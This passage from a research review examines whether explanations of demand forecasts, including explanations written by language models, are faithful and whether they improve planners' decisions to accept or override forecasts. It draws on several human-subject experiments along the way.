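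The researchers built pairs of cases with the same incident but different traffic beforehand, so that the correct answer changed. They checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the traffic conditions and whether the models got both cases right. Eight of the ten models mentioned the conditions in more than 90 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, they got both cases right only 4 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. On a smaller sample, people got 47 per cent of pairs right, and the best model got 30 per cent.

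This measure probably understates how much the explanations reflect the models' predictions, because it counts a model as failing if it reacted to the traffic but chose the wrong level. One of the finance cases shows a clearer mismatch between explanation and prediction. MiniMax-M3 received the same share prices twice, once with news that analysts had downgraded the company and once with news of an upgrade. Its explanation changed from bad news to good news, but it predicted a strong fall both times.

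*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares language models' accounts of which inputs raised or lowered their predictions with measured Shapley values on financial data. Accounts from Google's Gemma-2-9B matched the measured direction 50 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent when the model also had to give its reasons. The inputs' names seem to influence the accounts more than the data do. A language model's account might therefore list an input called "promotion" as having raised the forecast whether or not it did.

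*TFRBench* (2026) scores forecasting systems' reasoning as well as their accuracy on ten data sets. Gong and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind mainly check whether the reasoning is complete and coherent, not whether the forecast depends on it.

### Two systems for planners

*Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a planning system for a car manufacturer with about 6,000 spare parts in more than 90 countries. An ensemble of statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning models makes the forecasts, and two language-model agents write about the results. One gives technical staff error measures, unusual cases and ideas for improving the models. The other gives business staff risks, opportunities and recommended next steps.

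The system's instructions include checks on the numbers. For example, country totals must add up to the overall change, and the text must not give a percentage change when the previous month was zero. These checks can catch wrong figures but not unsupported advice. In one example, a brake part sells in large numbers at a low average price, and the suggested response includes pricing tests. A test is reasonable because sales totals do not show how customers would react to a new price. Venkatachalam reports no test of the written explanations and no study with users.

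JD.com's TimeHF 2.0 uses text as an input instead. Staff describe their campaign plans in ordinary language, and a language model turns these notes into numbers that the forecasting model combines with past sales. Han and colleagues tested the system on 200,000 products from January to September 2026. Its daily accuracy for regional warehouses was 19.4 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the company's original deep-learning model. Without the text, it was still 18.0 per cent higher, so most of the gain came from other changes.

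TimeHF 2.0 does not write explanations. Han and colleagues warn that its attention patterns do not faithfully explain why a forecast changed. They plan a later version that explains its own forecasts, and they want to test whether the explanations match the numbers and change sensibly when an input changes.

Planners could already get a simple explanation from a what-if forecast that leaves out the note. A language model could then describe the difference between the two forecasts in a sentence, and a program could check that sentence.

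## Whether explanations improve the decisions of forecast users

An explanation may not improve a planner's decisions even if a program has checked it against the model. The planner also has to read it correctly, override the bad forecasts and leave the good ones alone. Only experiments with people can show whether planners do this, and few such experiments have used demand forecasts.

### Relying on the right forecasts

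Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's predictions when they are probably right and rejecting them when they are probably wrong. No demand forecast is exactly right, so for a planner, appropriate reliance means following the forecast when it is better than the planner's own judgment and overriding it otherwise. Overreliance is following forecasts the planner should have changed, and underreliance is changing forecasts the planner should have followed.

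Suppose the water forecast is better than the manager's own estimate on eight Saturdays out of ten, and the other two follow notices to boil tap water. Without an explanation, the manager overrides five forecasts, including both bad ones, and so makes seven good decisions. With a persuasive chart, the manager accepts all ten forecasts and makes eight good decisions. But if each of the three needless overrides added 20 bottles of error and each missed notice adds 100, the avoidable error rises from 60 bottles to 200. A study that counted accepted forecasts or good decisions would still show an improvement.

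Trust, satisfaction and a feeling of understanding are even less direct indicators of good decisions, but researchers often measure them because questionnaires are easy to run. Many also use proxy tasks, such as Aksu and colleagues' simulatability test, in which people predict what the AI will do instead of making decisions themselves.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared proxy tasks and users' ratings with actual decisions. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right three times in four, explained its answer either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and they trusted and preferred the version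 that showed similar meals. In a separate experiment, people answered the question themselves with the AI's help. They trusted and preferred the list of ingredients but noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw similar meals, so choosing the display by their preference would have led to more missed errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it, and often do because thinking takes effort. They also cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful ones did.

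### Showing the parts of a Prophet forecast

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reports the closest test of a readable model with people adjusting sales forecasts. Feddersen, who also helped design HNAM, used Prophet, whose forecasts are sums of parts, to forecast 14 days of sales for each of ten food products from the Walmart data. Feddersen selected online workers in the United States who worked in management or sales, or were students aiming for such jobs, and each reviewed the forecasts for three products.

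Each worker used one of three displays. The opaque display showed past sales and the forecast. The transparent display also showed the parts that add up to the forecast. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, it showed a general level of 72 units, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 for a Monday and plus 43.1 for the holiday, which makes about 70. Users of either display could drag the daily forecasts up or down. The adjustable display showed the same parts and let users redraw them, for instance by raising the effect of every Monday.

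| | Opaque | Transparent | Transparent and adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Forecasts adjusted | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Total size of changes, as a share of the model's total error | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| Error after changes, relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that relative error | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

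A relative error above 1 means that users' changes made the forecasts worse, which happened on average in all three groups. The differences in error between the groups were not statistically significant. Users who saw the parts made fewer and smaller changes, and results varied least among those with the transparent display. Seeing the parts may have discouraged some wild guesses, but it did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

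People using the adjustable display made the fewest changes, but their changes were the largest and most erratic. They made four of the five largest changes in the experiment, all four by redrawing a part of the forecast instead of moving single days. Lowering the Monday effect in the water forecast, for example, spoils every Monday instead of just one.

Users were most satisfied with the opaque display, and the gap between it and the adjustable display was statistically significant. The satisfaction score combined four ratings, including how well users thought they understood the model. People who had seen no explanation rated their understanding highest, and people who had seen the parts and could also change them rated it lowest. Feddersen calls this "ignorance is bliss". Perhaps people who saw the parts learned how much they did not know, and so rated their understanding lower.

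Several features of the experiment limit what a retailer can conclude from it. Participants had no information about sales beyond what the screen showed, so they had little chance of beating the model. But they earned $0.20 for each percentage point of improvement, up to $1 a product, and lost nothing if they made the forecast worse. Leaving it alone earned nothing. The three versions ran at the same time, and the opaque one paid best per hour because it had the least to read. Experienced workers may have picked it for that reason, and they would have noticed that they could change every forecast without losing money. This could explain part of the difference in the number of changes.

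An early version of the experiment was closer to a planner's job. For one product, participants learned that the market had recently shifted on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the model had missed the change in sales. For another, an imaginary colleague gave bad advice. About half of the ten people who tried this version were confused by an important part of it, so Feddersen removed both complications.

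Averaged over participants, changes to the forecasts improved accuracy only for products on which Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing, a basic statistical method. One forecast was visibly too low, and participants made it more accurate by raising it. Changes greatly reduced accuracy only where Prophet was clearly better than the basic method. People can therefore recognise some bad forecasts from a chart of past sales alone, without any explanation.

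### When the planner knows something the model does not

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025), participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Unlike Feddersen's participants, they sometimes had useful information that the algorithm did not use. The best response was to stay close to the algorithm most of the time and move away from it when the private information mattered.

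Participants tended instead towards what the researchers call naïve advice weighting, in which they averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's and gave the algorithm about the same weight every time. Suppose the water manager always weights the two equally. On a normal hot Saturday with a promotion, the forecast is 160 bottles and the manager guesses 140, so the average is 150, which is worse than the forecast. After a notice to boil tap water, the manager correctly expects 260 but the forecast is still 160, so the average is 210, which is 50 bottles short. The manager gave the forecast too little weight in the first case and too much in the second. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

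In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them. Prediction error fell by 25 per cent because people became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's number, and error fell by 34 per cent.

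The second experiment is the best evidence so far that transparency about a demand forecast improves decisions. It used about the simplest explanation possible, a list of the model's inputs. Such a list avoids the difficulties with faithfulness because it involves no Shapley values, reference or treatment of missing inputs. It also helps users avoid double counting. But it does not show how much detail the model received about a promotion, and a planner in a real company is often unsure whether news is private, since last Saturday's sales may already reflect it.

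*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap mathematically. In the model, a person has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. The recommendation's effect depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. One possible error is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. A manager who thinks "the forecast is high, and it's going to be hot as well" makes this error if the forecast is high because of the heat.

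Examples of past cases may help people in a different way. *Improving AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Weller, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,330 forecasts from an online sales-forecasting experiment that used factual examples, which show a comparable case, and counterfactual examples, which show what would have led to a different forecast. Both improved accuracy, but factual examples improved it more because they made people better at choosing when to overrule the AI. Counterfactual examples worked mainly by making people deviate less from the AI's forecasts, which the researchers attribute to mental overload.

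If people follow a forecast because its explanation has tired them out, they will follow a bad forecast too. The gain from the counterfactual examples would therefore probably shrink, or become a loss, on products where the model is often wrong. An average improvement in accuracy does not show whether people judged the forecasts better or just stopped questioning them.

Vössing, Kühl and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, worked with a company whose AI predicts restaurants' revenue. The company's customers sometimes adjust the predictions to account for events or weather that the AI handles poorly. In two case studies, the researchers showed users the AI's reasoning and the sources of its uncertainty. Users trusted the AI more when they saw its reasoning and less when they saw what made it uncertain, and their adjustments became more accurate.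 Judging the displays by trust alone would have favored showing the reasoning over the uncertainty, but planners need warnings that lower their trust in unreliable forecasts. Two case studies with one industry partner can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### Explanations that mainly persuade

Research on explanations in forecasting software began well before modern machine learning, often to get people to accept the computer's numbers. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, cite one earlier forecasting experiment in which either a technical or a managerial explanation increased acceptance and confidence. In their own study, they gave 116 business students 30 charts of share prices, each with a forecast for the next week, a 95 per cent interval and an explanation that was long or short, and firmly or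 cautiously worded.

Students changed between 41 and 45 per cent of the single-number forecasts in every group, regardless of the explanation's length or wording. The explanations had some effect on the intervals. Students changed the width least when the text was long and confident, by 13.7 per cent on average, compared with 16.9 per cent when it was long but cautious.

What the students thought of an explanation mattered much more. One class of 47 students also rated how useful each explanation was.

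| Student's rating of the explanation | Single-number forecasts changed | Average percentage error after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Of no real value | 41.3% | 19.8% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Gönül and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their study can't show whether explanations helped at all. They conclude that explanations persuade people who find them informative, and that accuracy then improves. But students who already agreed with a forecast may have found its explanation helpful for that reason. Volatile series would also have produced larger errors and might have made any explanation look wrong.

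The share prices in the charts were also artificial. The researchers had generated them from a trend and random noise, and a standard statistical method had made the forecasts from the series alone. One of the explanations nevertheless attributed a rise to a new government subsidy. That explanation could not be faithful to the forecast or true of the data, but students still found the explanations somewhat helpful on average. Accepting the forecast was usually wise in this study because nobody had outside information. In a company where staff know why some forecasts are wrong, equally persuasive explanations would lead them to accept those forecasts too.

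Röder and Seiter (2024), in *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts*, registered an experiment to compare two modern kinds of explanation for sales forecasts. About 540 participants were to act as convenience store managers and estimate next month's sales. They would then see an AI forecast with no explanation, with the importance of each input, or with a counterfactual explanation, and set a sales target. The registry entry lists the dates as 11 to 22 March 2025 but includes no results.

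Even with results, the experiment would provide little evidence on whether explanations prevent bad overrides, because its main outcome is whether people pay to ask a supervisor for advice. A secondary outcome is the weight they give the AI's forecast. If a manager first guesses 120 bottles, sees a forecast of 160 and settles on 140, the weight is a half. A higher weight is an improvement only when the forecast is better than the guess.

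The field experiments on overrides in retail did not vary the explanations staff saw. As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have given explanations to a random half of a company's working demand planners and withheld them from the rest. Such a trial would need to record each planner's forecast before and after the explanation appeared, as well as actual sales, so that researchers could tell good overrides from bad ones.

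### Transparent models and missed errors

The largest experiments on transparency come from another numerical prediction task, pricing apartments. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

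In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each. They then judged ten ordinary apartments and two odd ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. On the odd apartments, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model than people who saw only its prediction.

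The group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, staying close to it and estimating prices. The researchers attribute this to information overload, since people working through the coefficients may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a short text pointing this out, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

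A planner's screen could have the same effect. If a clerk has included a wholesale order in last Saturday's sales, a list of coefficients would not draw attention to the wrong figure. An attribution chart might do better, because it would show past sales adding hundreds of bottles to the forecast, but these experiments did not test attributions.

### Explanations that start an argument

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that gave SHAP explanations to counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. A boosted-tree model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more, and counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw the six inputs that had contributed most to the rating,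 while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the rating. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

The model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk. Counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower its rating for graduates, which suggests that they believed the opposite. When education was not among the inputs listed in the explanation, counsellors' final ratings of people the model rated as high risk were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate at centres with explanations than at centres without them. When education was listed, the loss was about 10 points larger, and most of the additional loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating.

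Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one input they disagreed with and away from others that mattered. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes a related mistake. The line "college education" explains why the model gave a high rating, but people can easily misread it as a claim that a degree keeps someone out of work. Counsellors were also more confident in their rating when the explanation listed inputs they considered strong causes, whether or not the rating was right.

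Explanations could lead demand planners to reject a sound forecast or become too confident in a faulty one. A planner who sees "rain +8" on the water forecast and knows that rain keeps people at home may cut the forecast, although the model has only learned that rainy weekends in this town coincide with football matches. Another planner who sees "heat +20" and agrees may feel surer of a forecast that started from the wrong sales figure.

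The researchers assigned whole job centres, only six in all, to the two groups, so other differences between centres could account for the general loss of 3.5 points. Those differences are less likely to explain why the loss was so much larger when one particular input appeared on the screen. Many of the people in the study were looking for work during the pandemic, when the model or the counsellors may have been wrong about graduates for unusual reasons. The counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy. Wan and colleagues want future systems to provide it, along with the likely reasons why a model has learned a surprising pattern.

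In a small study by Chen and colleagues, 26 people talked through their reasoning while predicting a person's income from personal details or classifying a short biography. Scores for each input did not improve their decisions and led them to follow more of the AI's mistakes. Seeing two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer, helped more, and the people and the AI together then did better than either alone. However, most participants knew machine learning well, and the paper cites another experiment in which examples did worse than input scores, so the advantage of examples is not settled.

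### Showing a track record

Unlike attributions, the examples that worked in that study show how the AI's earlier predictions turned out. A manager ordering bottled water could see that on the last two hot Saturdays with a promotion, the model forecast 160 and 155 bottles and the store sold 171 and 149. The manager could read this in a few seconds without an explanation of how the model works.

Showing planners a forecast's track record has had mixed results. McKinley and colleagues found that planners tend to overreact to errors from AI, and a record of only two past Saturdays could easily prompt this. An average over 30 comparable days would be steadier. Lim and O'Connor's experiment showed that displaying a record doesn't always change what people do.

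The record of overrides can also go to someone other than the person who made them. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied a supervisor who chooses between an AI's demand forecast and a planner's revised version. In one experiment, supervisors learned how often such revisions improve the forecast overall. They were still too optimistic about the revisions, and their choices were pulled towards the average. Such a pull lowers accuracy. If 70 per cent of a certain kind of revision help, a supervisor who accepts them all is right 70 per cent of the time, while one who accepts a random 70 per cent is right only 58 per cent of the time.

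In the second experiment, the supervisors saw separate probabilities for revisions of different direction and size. The distinction matters because large cuts have a much better record than increases. Supervisors used the guidance more when it was detailed and the probabilities were far apart. A retailer with a year of recorded overrides could produce such probabilities without knowing anything about the model.

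### Flagging the forecasts that are likely to be wrong

The warning in the apartment experiments shows that a short message about the specific case can help more than a full account of the model. Software could flag a water forecast when an input is outside its past range, when the product is new, or when the model has recently done worse than a simple benchmark. The benchmark check would have identified the products on which Feddersen's participants made useful changes.

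A notice to boil tap water would raise none of these flags, because the model's inputs would look normal. To find cases like this, a company can check whether its staff know something the model does not. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes comparing cases that look the same to the algorithm. Suppose the model forecast 160 bottles for each of 20 Saturdays with nearly identical inputs, and the manager wrote down an estimate before each one. If sales were usually higher on the Saturdays when the manager expected more, the manager has information that the model lacks, and the company should use those estimates for that kind of Saturday. If the estimates and sales are unrelated, it should ignore the estimates.

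This needs enough similar cases, and honest estimates recorded before the sales come in. A planner responsible for thousands of products could supply such estimates for only a few.

### Training people, and asking for their estimate first

Many of Feddersen's participants wrote that they could see the value of the tool but wanted more time or explanation to get used to it. Feddersen recommends extensive training, but the experiment did not test it. In the apartment study, people who could see the coefficients practiced on ten cases and saw the true price after each, but they did not learn to catch the odd apartments, perhaps because none of the practice cases were odd. Training on ordinary weeks may likewise do little to prepare forecast users for unusual ones, such as a week when the shelf was empty by noon.

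Another approach is to ask people for their own estimate before they see the forecast, which makes them think about the case. Participants in the third apartment experiment did this, and those who saw the coefficients corrected the odd predictions better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues cite a comparison of several ways of presenting AI advice in which people also did best when they had to decide first.

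In studies of naïve advice weighting, people who have made their own estimate tend to average it with the forecast. A demand planner may therefore do better to write down what is unusual about the week before looking at the forecast, without estimating total demand. The planner would then have checked for a notice or a festival but would have no number to average.

### Limiting the overrides themselves

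The rules for changing a forecast can matter as much as what people see. According to Feddersen's review, Paul Goodwin found in 2000 that people made fewer harmful changes, but still made the useful ones, when they had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it. A later experiment by Goodwin and colleagues compared guiding users with restricting them. Guidance could encourage necessary changes and discourage unnecessary ones, but excessive restrictions could lead to larger, more harmful changes. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people accept a model more readily if they can alter its answers a little.

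A company can also ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, rather than ask for their own forecast, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes. The water manager would enter "+100 for the notice" instead of "260". This helps because people's estimates are inconsistent. Suppose the manager's estimates vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 20 bottles for ordinary demand and 10 for the notice's effect. If the two errors are independent, the manager's random error has a standard deviation of about 22 bottles for a complete forecast and 10 for the adjustment alone.

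The theory predicts that this advantage grows as people become more erratic in using data the algorithm already has, and shrinks as they become more erratic in using their own information. Experiments with students and online workers supported both predictions. The most successful of Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments used the same principle, which leaves the planner free to make a large change when there is a strong reason for one.

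The strictest limit is to have either the person or the model decide each case. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. Unless they could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to assign each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

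Revilla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how far people intervene: automation, adjustable automation and augmentation. They found that people help least with short-term forecasts of erratic products, which suggests automating those first. But planners may have news about any product on any day that the model lacks, whereas a radiologist and an AI mostly look at the same image. A retailer that blocked all changes to forecasts for erratic products would prevent many bad changes, but it would also send only the forecast 160 bottles of water to a town that had just been told to boil its water. Leaving one field open for planners to enter a named event and its expected effect would avoid that.
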